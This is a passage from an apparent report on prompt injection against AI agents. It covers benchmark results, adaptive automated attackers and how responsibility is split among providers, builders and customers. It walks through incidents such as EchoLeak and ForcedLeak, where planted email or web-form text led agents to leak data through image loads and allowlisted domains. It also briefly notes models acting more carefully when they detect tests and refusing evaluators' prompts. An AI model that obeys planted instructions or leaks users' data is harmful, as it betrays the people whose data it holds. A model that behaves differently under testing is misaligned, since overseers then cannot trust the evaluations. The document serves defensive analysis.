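Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these figures are not a reliable guide to current ones. The breakdown is still worth imitating, because a builder who had seen only the coding result would have been badly misled about the risk of launching an agent that clicks through websites. Even within a single product, the rate can depend on where the text appears, as Guo and colleagues found with README and code files.

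Progress on one test doesn't always carry over to others. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate recorded so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But its scores on safety tests for coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt and 100 attempts, that chance is about 9.5%.

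Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and 5–6% succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model, Opus 4.5, at three numbers of attempts. The table compares the reported rates with the rates expected if each attempt were independent.

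| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no additional safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Every reported figure is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. This seems surprising, because an attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than one who repeats the same guess. For Opus 4.7, rounding could account for the whole difference, since a true success rate of 0.055% per attempt would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4% over 100 attempts. But rounding can't explain why Opus 4.5 reached 63% rather than 99%.

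The average probably levels off because repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios and keep failing in the much harder ones. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, says the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, has 19 scenarios. If attacks succeeded in only one of them, the average would be 5.3%.

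Suppose a model never failed in 18 of the 19 scenarios and failed 2% of the time in the last one. Its average failure rate for a single attempt would be about 0.1%. After 100 attempts, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario, and the average over all 19 would be 4.6%. Those averages are close to the published ones for Opus 4.7. The real failures may be more evenly spread, but the example shows why a team shouldn't treat 5% as the risk to its own product. The risk from a persistent attacker would be 87% if the product resembled the weak scenario and zero if it resembled any of the others.

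The weight to give the repeated-attempt rate depends on who can write to the input and how often. A stranger can easily send a hundred emails to a support address or open a hundred tickets, so for these inputs the rate after 100 attempts is more realistic than the single-attempt rate. Even that may be too low for an address that stays open for years. A policy document that two managers edit a few times a year is closer to the single-attempt case.

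At GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 independent attempts. The number of attempts needed is probably higher because scenarios differ in difficulty, but one sender can send 24 messages to a shared inbox in a morning. OpenAI's testers were also trying hard to break the model, unlike most people who write to a company.

Builders have some control over the number of attempts: they can limit how many messages the agent processes from one sender and avoid automatic replies that let an outsider work out what the agent did. They can't rely on counting failed attempts, because agents usually ignore a planted instruction without mentioning it. An attacker may also have practised elsewhere on the same model and sent the builder's agent only the message that worked. A prompt that works once can keep working, as the emailed prompt did in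 Anthropic's test.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of attacks becomes less informative as providers train against those attacks, and eventually every new model scores well. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that its latest model had "saturated" several of its benchmarks for indirect injection in browsing and developer tools, with accuracy above 97%. A saturated benchmark can still reveal that a model has become worse, but not which of two good models is better.

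The 12 published defences that researchers tested with adaptive attacks in October 2025 were mainly add-ons from research papers, so their poor results don't carry over directly to the training of commercial models. OpenAI has since tested its own models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses. It compared GPT-Red with human attackers on indirect-injection scenarios from an earlier public competition, using scenarios and goals that were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer than it was. The comparison also suggests that skilled attacks are getting cheaper, since a company can run an automated attacker as often as it likes and criminals may eventually have similar tools.

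GPT-Red also did well when it had only partial information about the model and harness of the working agents OpenAI tested it against, including a vending machine in OpenAI's office. In another trial, The Hacker News reports, it attacked a command-line coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. On ten tasks outside its training, GPT-Red got the agent to leak sensitive data more often than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to act as the attacker.

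The same research shows that providers can fix the weaknesses they find. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, any benchmark from before the discovery would have overstated GPT-5.1's resistance to injection, and current benchmarks may overstate the resistance of today's models to attacks that haven't been discovered yet.

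If a provider uses the same automated attacker for training and testing, its models may become better at resisting that attacker than at resisting others. OpenAI reports that its models now resist GPT-Red much better than before, which is encouraging, but results against an attacker that OpenAI didn't build would be stronger evidence.

### The lack of a shared benchmark

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. Companies tested their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verified the results. Anthropic suggested that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could maintain shared benchmarks with help from industry groups.

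Some outside tests now cover models from several companies, but their methods differ. In October, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presented an adaptive test of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives models long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, run ransomware or alter systems without authorisation. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones it has found in real products.

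PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's current models. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding that models are vulnerable, but a successful attack is still good evidence if others can check it. If PromptArmor is right, the lack of successful attacks on this model in other benchmarks reflects the choice of attacks at least as much as the model's strength.

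Gray Swan's benchmarks are the closest thing to a common measure, since an outside firm runs them and the results cover several models, but system cards that cite them are still hard to compare. Opus 5's figure is a rate after 15 attempts on one Gray Swan test, while Opus 4.7's is a rate after 100 attempts on another. Providers also change their tests between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but based this partly on a new benchmark, so readers can't directly compare the new scores with those in older cards.

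*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, it will resist injection better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's finding isn't specific to injection, where the effect may be small, but a builder can reduce the uncertainty by testing the agent in a copy of the real product with realistic data.

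### When the model changes

The provider can change the model an agent uses, and sometimes a different model answers, though builders often treat the model as fixed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

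Such a switch can make an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. The adaptive coding attacks had a success rate of 2.09% against Opus 4.8, five times the rate against Fable 5. A builder who had chosen Fable 5 for its resistance to injection would have had less protection in some sessions without knowing which ones. The topics that triggered the switch included cybersecurity, so a security team's agent was more likely to be affected than a travel assistant.

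Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several respects, and gives separate advice on approval rules and on instructions written for older models. A rule such as "ask before sending anything outside the company" may therefore work differently even after an ordinary upgrade. The builder should repeat its injection tests before switching, as it would for any other new component.

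### What to ask a provider

A small builder may get no answers beyond the system card, while a large customer can ask for more and put some of it in a contract. These questions cover what the published figures most often leave open:

- **What are the results for each type of input?** A team launching an email agent needs figures for email and attachments. An average that includes coding tasks could hide a weakness.
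- **What are the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts?** The provider should say whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and how the failures are distributed. Ten scenarios with one failure each call for a different response from one scenario with ten.
- **Who designed the attacks, and could they adapt?** It helps to know whether the provider also trained the model on attacks from the same source.
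- **Which safeguards were on during the tests, and do customers get them?** Results from the provider's own product may depend on classifiers that a builder who rents only the model doesn't have.
- **Which model will answer, and how much notice will there be before it changes?** The builder should ask whether it can stay on a fixed version, for how long, and whether the response identifies the model that produced it.
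- **Does monitoring cover the builder's traffic?** If it does, the builder should ask how long the provider keeps the text and whether it will report an attack on the builder's agent.
- **Has anyone outside the company repeated the tests?** If so, the builder should ask for the full results, including the scenarios in which the model failed.

If the provider can't answer one of these questions, the builder can sometimes find the answer by testing its own product. If it can't, the builder should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

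## Arguments over who is responsible

When an injection succeeds, each company involved can usually name another that should have stopped it. Part of the disagreement is about the word "responsible". A model provider that denies responsibility for a leak may mean that it couldn't have prevented the leak, that it never agreed to prevent it, that it did nothing wrong, or that it won't pay for the damage. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

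### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a hotel receipt contains a hidden instruction, and an expenses agent follows it by emailing an employee's bank details to a stranger. The table separates four questions people might mean when they ask who was responsible.

| Sense | Question | Possible answer for the hotel receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to prevent | Who could have stopped it? | The provider, by training the model to resist better, or the builder, by not letting the agent email strangers |
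| Agreement | Who had taken on the job of stopping it? | The builder, if it had promised to screen attachments, or perhaps nobody |
| Blame | Who behaved worse than they should have? | The attacker, and anyone who neglected a reasonable precaution |
| Payment | Who has to bear the cost? | Whoever the law or a contract names |

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between causal, role, moral and legal responsibility, drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Under its definition, a party is causally responsible if its contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the outcome. In the hotel receipt case, that includes the attacker, the provider, the builder, the employer and the employee who uploaded the photo. Since all of them meet this test, it can't determine how to divide the work of prevention.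 It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the leak and at what cost.

Porter and colleagues also suggest that a party's duty should be clear, appropriate to the context, achievable with the party's abilities and support, and compatible with its other duties. Achievability matters most for prompt injection, because nobody knows how to prevent it completely and it is unfair to blame a company for failing to do so.

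On one view, AI systems can't be morally or legally responsible, because they can't choose to act differently, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that the agent made the decision.

Responsibility for paying can be separate from the other three senses of responsibility. An insurer might cover the employee's loss even though it couldn't have prevented the loss and did nothing wrong. Who pays depends on contracts and law, while public arguments about prompt injection are mostly about prevention, agreement and blame.

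### The builder is responsible

The case against the application builder has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The builder chooses what the agent reads and what it may do.
2. Those choices determine how much harm an injected instruction can do.
3. Whoever makes those choices has the job of keeping attackers from misusing the application.
4. Therefore, preventing prompt injection is the builder's job.

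Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, states this position most clearly in *Prompt injection security*, part of its documentation for Bedrock, a service that lets builders use AI models in their own products. AWS accepts responsibility for its data centres, its networks and Bedrock, but writes that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It calls prompt injection an application-level concern and compares it with SQL injection, where Amazon supplies secure database engines but customers have to write code that doesn't let visitors slip commands into a query.

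The premises about the builder's choices are well supported. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 comments on agent security that companies and other organisations sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March. The consensus was that indirect prompt injection is the top threat. Several organisations, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that an agent needs at least one layer of protection that enforces fixed rules from outside the model. The builder is usually best placed to add this layer.

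Builders can also partly control how often the model follows planted text. In *INFUSE*, adding protective instructions to the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of cases chosen because attacks often succeeded in them. The effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models. A builder that skips such an easy measure without testing it can't put all the blame on the provider.

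The argument for blaming builders is weak where it compares prompt injection to SQL injection. Programmers can fairly be blamed for not using parameterised queries, but agent builders have no equivalent for natural language, which is why David C calls the comparison dangerous.

AWS's advice to customers has the same weakness. It recommends removing or escaping special characters, using parameterised queries, and not joining input to other text. These steps can protect a database from harmful queries that an agent sends, but they don't protect the agent from a malicious instruction in an email. The instruction can be written in ordinary English without special characters, and the harness must add the email to the model's context for the agent to read it. AWS also refers mainly to "user input", and an optional check in Bedrock uses a model to judge whether that input is safe. A builder who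 took this literally might screen only what the user types and overlook what the agent reads later.

Builders therefore cannot meet a duty to prevent every injection. Defenders of the AWS position can argue instead for a weaker duty to limit the harm an injection can do. Their premises support this duty just as well, and builders can meet it because they control the agent's permissions and outbound channels. The duty also still applies when the model fails in a way nobody predicted.

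Even the duty to list and audit an agent's data sources has to suit the builder's size. Wallsten and Lam report that ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned against guidance that assumes developers have the resources of the largest technology companies. A three-person firm can decide not to give its agent an email tool, but it probably can't search for new attacks on a model as thoroughly as the model's provider can.

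AWS's documentation divides responsibility between AWS and the customer, and mentions the model provider only as a source of further guidance. AWS may be right that it isn't responsible for how another company's model treats a planted instruction, but it doesn't follow that the customer is, because the company that trained the model is also involved.

The history of SQL injection supports giving suppliers some of the work. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults and methods. Programmers could have used parameterised queries for much of that time, but the problem shrank partly because their tools made this safe method easier to use. An agent's builder can't change the defaults of tools that other companies supply.

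### The provider is responsible

The argument against the model provider starts with the model's failure to ignore the planted text:

1. An injection succeeds because the model follows text that it should treat only as information.
2. Only the provider can retrain the model to do this less often.
3. The provider sells the model for agents that read strangers' text, and it knows about the weakness.
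4. A company that sells a product for a particular use is responsible for the weaknesses it knows the product has in that use.
5. Therefore, the provider is responsible when an injection succeeds.

A public competition produced good evidence that training affects how well a model resists prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. The paper attributes more of this variation to the model's family and training methods than to its general capability. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates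 themselves.

Providers also know how their models will be used. Anthropic sells access to Claude in Chrome, an agent that browses the web, and has called the open web "an unusually adversarial environment for an agent". It first released the product to about a thousand subscribers, used what it learned to build safeguards, and then offered it to all paying users. This was a careful launch, but it also means Anthropic can't say it didn't expect the agent to read hostile pages.

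The main objection is based on the same competition, in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. If a provider had a duty to prevent every injection, it could comply only by no longer selling models for agents. Anyone who thinks providers should do that would be criticizing the decision to sell, and the criticism would apply equally to a provider that had worked hard on resistance and one that had ignored the problem.

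A provider that can't remove a flaw can still measure it, publish the results and warn customers. Drug companies can't eliminate every side effect either, but they are expected to test for them and list them. A model provider is well placed to do the same because it can test a model before anyone builds on it.

Builders and users need this information because they can't easily get it themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system and how a failure would affect them, but may not know about limitations that companies further up the supply chain have found. Organisations in regulated industries are being asked to accept a risk they can't estimate because, as Anthropic told NIST, they lack standard ways to measure how serious prompt injection is for their own uses.

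A provider can also use a warning to avoid responsibility. Anthropic tells customers that its safeguards "are not a guarantee" and encourages them to think carefully about an agent's tools, data and permissions. That is good advice, but it applies to every model and doesn't help a builder decide whether to let a particular agent read support tickets. A warning should count in the provider's favour only if it is specific enough to change what a builder does, for example by giving attack success rates for the kind of input the agent will read.

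### Responsibility is shared

Most industry statements reject the pure form of both positions. An injection does harm only if the model follows the planted text, the harness passes on the request, a tool carries it out, and the agent has access to something valuable. Different companies control these steps, and each can interrupt the attack. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that no company in the chain sees or controls the whole system. If so, it would be a mistake to give any one of them full responsibility.

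The Frontier Model Forum said in June that it expects developers to keep improving their models' defences, those who deploy agents to use sandboxes and limited permissions, and users to decide how far to trust an agent. It also recommends separate security guidance for each party, covering the layers that party controls.

Anthropic likewise argues that an agent needs protection in its model, harness, tools and environment, because each kind of control catches different failures. Some readers, such as Pik (2026) in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, take this to mean that the provider is responsible for the model and the deploying organisation for the other three components. Anthropic doesn't assign the components to anyone, and it builds the harness itself in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Pik's company sells software to secure the three components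 that he assigns to customers.

Google's *Risks*, a catalogue in its Secure AI Framework, divides responsibility between "model creators", who train models, and "model consumers", who use them to build products. It lists prompt injection as a risk that both can reduce. But it makes consumers alone responsible for dealing with "rogue actions", the unintended things an agent does with its tools, including those caused by an injection. In effect, both roles share the work of stopping an injection, but consumers have to limit the damage if it succeeds, which fits what each role controls.

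When everyone agrees that security is shared but nobody has agreed to a specific task, each party can assume that another will act. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), a member of a security company describes reporting flaws in several AI tools and being told almost every time, "It's not our problem." The vendors reportedly accepted responsibility for the model but considered prompt injection, user error and browser security outside the scope of their security programmes. The article illustrates the risk, but it is weak evidence about any particular company because it doesn't name the vendors or give their side.

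Some of these gaps are in the published statements themselves. The Frontier Model Forum lists suppliers of tools and harnesses among the parties, but it only describes them, while it assigns tasks to other parties. Google's two roles don't cover a business that buys a finished agent and connects it to its own data.

### Assigning each duty to the party in control

The best reply to this objection is to divide the work into specific duties and give each one to whoever controls the relevant component. The most detailed attempt is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, published in May 2026 by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

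CoSAI illustrates the rule with a customer service chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection. It makes four parties accountable for different things:

- **The model provider** answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- **The cloud or platform provider** answers for protections such as keeping one customer's processes separate from another's.
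- **The application developer** answers for guardrails, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and responding to the incident.

This gives an investigator specific questions to ask, such as whether the provider had documented the weakness. CoSAI also expects each party to have evidence that it did its part, such as test reports from the provider or a risk register from the deploying organisation.

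However, CoSAI doesn't follow its own rule everywhere. In a table that assigns responsibility for each kind of text in a prompt, it marks retrieved documents as "Shared" when the customer builds on a managed platform. Indirect injections often arrive through these documents. The label would be more useful if CoSAI divided the shared responsibility into specific duties. The deploying organisation can control who edits the documents, the builder can control how the harness passes them to the model, and the provider can train the model not to obey them.

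CoSAI also adjusts accountability to how independently the agent works. If a person starts every action, the user or organisation is mainly accountable. As the agent gains independence, more of the accountability passes to the application developer, and eventually the supplier of the agent platform shares it. This makes sense because a person who starts a task and reads the result an hour later has little control over the steps in between.

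The table below applies the same principle to the five parties involved in a typical agent. Individual entries are debatable, but each party can carry out the duty assigned to it.

| Party | What it controls | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training and model versions | Reduce and measure attack success, publish useful results, and give notice of changes |
| Application builder | The harness, default permissions and exits | Limit what an injection can reach, test the product, and restrict untested sources |
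| Connector supplier | The connector's code and tool descriptions | Announce changes and disclose where the data comes from |
| Deploying organisation | The accounts and data it connects | Find out who can write to each source and grant only the access the agent needs |
| User | The tasks and some approvals | Follow the organisation's rules and report strange behaviour |

Users have the lightest duties because they rarely see the planted text and, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed, are poor at catching its effects. Most users could not fulfill a duty to catch injections, and giving them one would mainly help companies shift the blame.

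Assigning duties by control can let companies avoid those duties by handing control to customers. A builder could let customers change every setting and then say that the customer was in charge. To prevent this, control has to include the defaults a company sets and the options it offers. A builder that ships an agent with unrestricted email access has made a decision about that access, even if the customer could have turned it off.

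The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) divides security tasks among five roles in the supply chain, but also names an "Agent Owner" who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and can't pass it to anyone else. Someone harmed by the agent therefore knows whom to approach without having to work out which component failed, though the owner may have to answer for an AI model it can't inspect.

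These approaches are compatible if they apply to different relationships. The owner can answer to outsiders for the whole agent, while each supplier answers to the owner for its own component. The owner can then be accountable to a customer without being at fault, and can still ask a supplier why it gave no notice of a change.

A list of duties should cover the response to an attack as well as its prevention. The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that companies should settle who can act, who can stop an action, who can prove what happened, and who pays. Stopping an agent and proving what it did are easy to overlook. The builder may have records of tool calls while the deploying organisation has the email logs, and an investigator will need both. If neither has agreed to keep its records, it may be impossible to find out which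 duty somebody neglected.

### Four thought experiments

Simple cases that change one thing at a time are a good way to test these positions. In each case below, an agent follows a planted instruction and someone loses data.

#### One model in two products

Suppose two companies build agents on the same model. One runs its agent in a closed sandbox with a few narrow tools, and the other gives its agent broad access to files and stored passwords. Both agents read the same poisoned document, and the model follows the injected instructions both times, but only the second company loses anything. Anthropic gave NIST almost the same example and wrote that the failure was identical but the consequences were not.

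This case supports holding the builder responsible. The provider supplied the same model to both companies, so the provider's actions cannot explain why only one lost data. The second builder could have prevented the loss with the measures the first builder used.

But the result depends on which part of the system stays the same. Suppose the product is fixed, but one version of the agent uses the competition's most resistant model and the other uses its least resistant. The builder has done the same thing in both cases, and the choice of model makes the difference. Together, the two comparisons show that each party could have reduced the risk, not that only one was responsible.

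The model failed at the first company too, so the provider has the same reason to investigate and warn other customers, even though that company lost nothing. If companies report only injections that cause damage, the provider will miss failures in well-designed products and underestimate how often its model follows planted instructions.

#### A model update that weakens resistance

A builder tests its support agent with a model that follows 0.5% of planted instructions. The provider then replaces the model without changing its name, and the new version follows 5%. If the agent receives 1,000 planted instructions a year, the number it is expected to follow rises from 5 to 50.

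If the provider changed the model without notice, it deserves most of the blame for the increase. It controlled the update and could have measured the new model's resistance to prompt injection. The builder could have repeated its tests every day, but that is a lot to expect of a small company when the provider could have announced the change.

Responsibility shifts toward the builder if the provider published the new version's worse result a month in advance and let customers keep the old version. A builder that upgraded anyway, without running its own tests, made an avoidable choice. It could not reasonably assume that a more capable model would be safer. Across the 19 models in *INFUSE*, attack success had only a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

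The builder's duty to limit harm applies in both versions of the case. If the agent could make payments without supervision, even the old model would have allowed about five bad ones a year. The provider may be to blame for the other 45, but the builder was relying on the model for protection it had never fully provided.

#### A connector that changes after approval

An employer approves a travel connector that returns prices and dates from a booking company. Six months later, the supplier adds hotel reviews from a partner's website without telling anyone, and one review contains an instruction for the agent.

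The simplest positions give poor answers here because neither the provider nor the employer changed anything. Dividing responsibility only between the builder and the provider leaves out the company that caused the change. Google's catalogue has this problem because it includes plugins that pass along content from other services but makes model consumers alone responsible for dealing with them.

The supplier had the best opportunity to prevent the harm because it could have announced the change with almost no effort, but it may not have agreed to do so. A company that sells the connector to businesses can reasonably be expected to announce such changes, while a volunteer who published it for free may have promised nothing. In that case, the organisation that chose to rely on the volunteer's work has taken on the task of watching for changes, and should either do so or use another connector.

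The builder still has some responsibility, because it knew that remotely hosted connectors can change. Checking for changed tool descriptions might not have caught this change, but the builder could have kept the reviews from reaching the model by accepting only prices and dates from the connector.

Suppliers may not take on these duties unless customers press them to. Anthropic told NIST that the market currently rewards companies for releasing connectors quickly and connecting to as many services as possible, and that there is no shared standard for what counts as secure enough. A deploying organisation that wants notice of changes should therefore ask for it before approving a connector.

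#### A source the builder never tested

A builder sells an agent that uses a company's internal manuals to answer questions, and tests it thoroughly on those manuals. A customer then connects the company's public support forum to the agent. A stranger posts an instruction there, and the agent reveals part of an internal manual in its next public reply.

The customer knew that anyone could post on the forum, and the builder didn't know that the customer would connect it. If the customer had to get around a technical restriction to connect it, the customer deserves most of the blame.

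Now suppose the product has a button labelled "Add any source" and gives every source the same permissions. The builder didn't choose the forum, but it invited customers to add sources like it and decided what permissions those sources would get. It could have treated new sources as untrusted by default, or blocked public replies until someone had reviewed the new setup. The customer should still have asked who could write on the forum, but the builder could have anticipated the problem too.

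CoSAI's framework gives conflicting answers about who is accountable for an agent's data connections. One table makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, with the customer doing some of the work. In the chatbot example, however, the deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot can access. Both answers are reasonable, because connecting a source involves two decisions. The customer decides to add a source, such as a forum, and the developer decides what the agent may do after reading it. Assigning these decisions separately would be clearer than looking for one owner of the connection.

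### When every party has done its part

An injection can succeed even if nobody neglected a duty. The provider may have measured the weakness and published the results, the builder may have kept permissions to a minimum, and the customer may have checked who could write to each source. An attacker can still find wording that works, and the agent can still misuse the limited access it needs for its job. The risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

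In such a case, only the attacker is to blame. But somebody decided to launch the agent knowing this could happen, and David C advises that the people who own that risk should understand that no product can remove it. They may owe the victim an explanation and some help even though they did nothing wrong. Establishing who was at fault won't settle who should bear the loss, so the companies have to agree on that in advance or leave it to the law.

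## How companies responded to four reported incidents

When somebody demonstrates prompt injection in a company's product, the company must decide whether it is a flaw, whether to fix it, and what to tell customers. Usually a security researcher finds the problem, reports it privately and delays publication for a while. The company's decisions show what it considers its responsibility better than its general statements about shared security do, because a fix costs money and often removes a feature.

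Four companies responded differently to incidents between June 2025 and February 2026. Microsoft repaired its own service without asking customers to do anything. Salesforce blocked one route by which data could leave and gave its customers a list to maintain. Anthropic declined to act on a report about Claude Desktop. Cline, which makes a coding tool, left a warning unanswered for more than five weeks and later admitted several mistakes. Only the Cline incident is known to have affected users. In the other three, researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do.

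Three of the flaws have Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which rate from 0 to 10 how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. The scores do not reflect how many people were exposed or who should fix the flaw. Microsoft scored the flaw in its own product, while outside security companies scored those in Salesforce's and Anthropic's products, so small differences between the scores mean little.

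### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their work email and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that one incoming email could make Copilot send some of that material to an outsider, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025).

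Anyone who could email the employee could write to this input. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the message or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, the attack began when the employee later asked a business question. Copilot then retrieved the attacker's email along with the relevant company data and followed the email's instructions.

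The heise online article *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that Copilot could read only the data each employee was allowed to see, but that this data could be sensitive. The limit kept an attacker who wrote to a junior employee away from the finance director's files, but an attacker could still reach them by writing to the director, whose own Copilot was allowed to open them.

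*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, describes how Copilot automatically loaded images in its answers, and how the attack sent data out through the resulting request to an outside server. Microsoft allowed images only from certain addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could pass the request on. The attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its filter for removing links. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Cowork's list of permitted addresses.

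Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and published an advisory on June 11. Customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft still listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, saying it did so for transparency.

GCVE's entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw in its own product 9.3 (critical), higher than the US National Vulnerability Database's rating of 7.5 (high). Microsoft assumed that an attacker could affect systems beyond the flawed component and alter some data, while the database's analysts assumed neither.

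Microsoft also said that it had no evidence of exploitation and that no customers were affected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation either, though it judged that an attacker could automate the attack. Customers would find it hard to check Microsoft's statement because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and a successful theft would have looked like an answer to an employee's question followed by an image loading from a Microsoft address.

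Microsoft was clearly responsible for fixing EchoLeak because it built the harness, ran the service and chose the permitted addresses. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the parts of a prompt by source, filtering inputs and outputs more strictly, basing access on where data came from, and tightening the rules on what a page may load. All of these are jobs for the application builder, and none requires retraining the model. Microsoft accepted the job of preventing the flaw by repairing it and publishing an advisory, but this did not amount to admitting fault or offering to pay for a loss.

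### ForcedLeak: a web form read by Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer and sales records. A company can put a form on its website for people interested in its products, and Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a sales record, or "lead". The security firm Noma found that text in such a form could make Agentforce leak other records. Noma reported the flaw, ForcedLeak, on July 28, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

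Anyone who could visit the website could write to this input. Dataconomy notes that these forms typically have a description field for comments, so an attacker had plenty of room for free text. As with EchoLeak, the text did nothing until an employee asked the agent about it, perhaps days after the form was submitted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists customers' contact details, information about pending sales and internal communications among the data an attacker could have taken. The data would have gone out through the expired web domain that Salesforce had left on its list of approved addresses. Noma rated the flaw 9.4.

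Salesforce took back control of the domain. From September 8, six weeks after the report, it also stopped Agentforce from sending output to any web address not on a list of "Trusted URLs". Noma made the flaw public on September 25, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that each customer's administrators must maintain the list, adding every outside domain their agents need, such as a feedback form or a help site, or Salesforce will block the links. This division of labour is sensible because Salesforce can block unknown addresses by default but can't know which help sites a particular customer uses.

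Customers can now repeat Salesforce's original mistake if a domain on their own list expires. When an administrator approves an address for an agent, that address is also allowed throughout the company's Salesforce system. Administrators can approve whole groups of addresses with a wildcard, but PromptArmor advises against any wildcard that covers sites where outsiders can publish content. It also recommends blocking images from an approved domain unless the company needs them.

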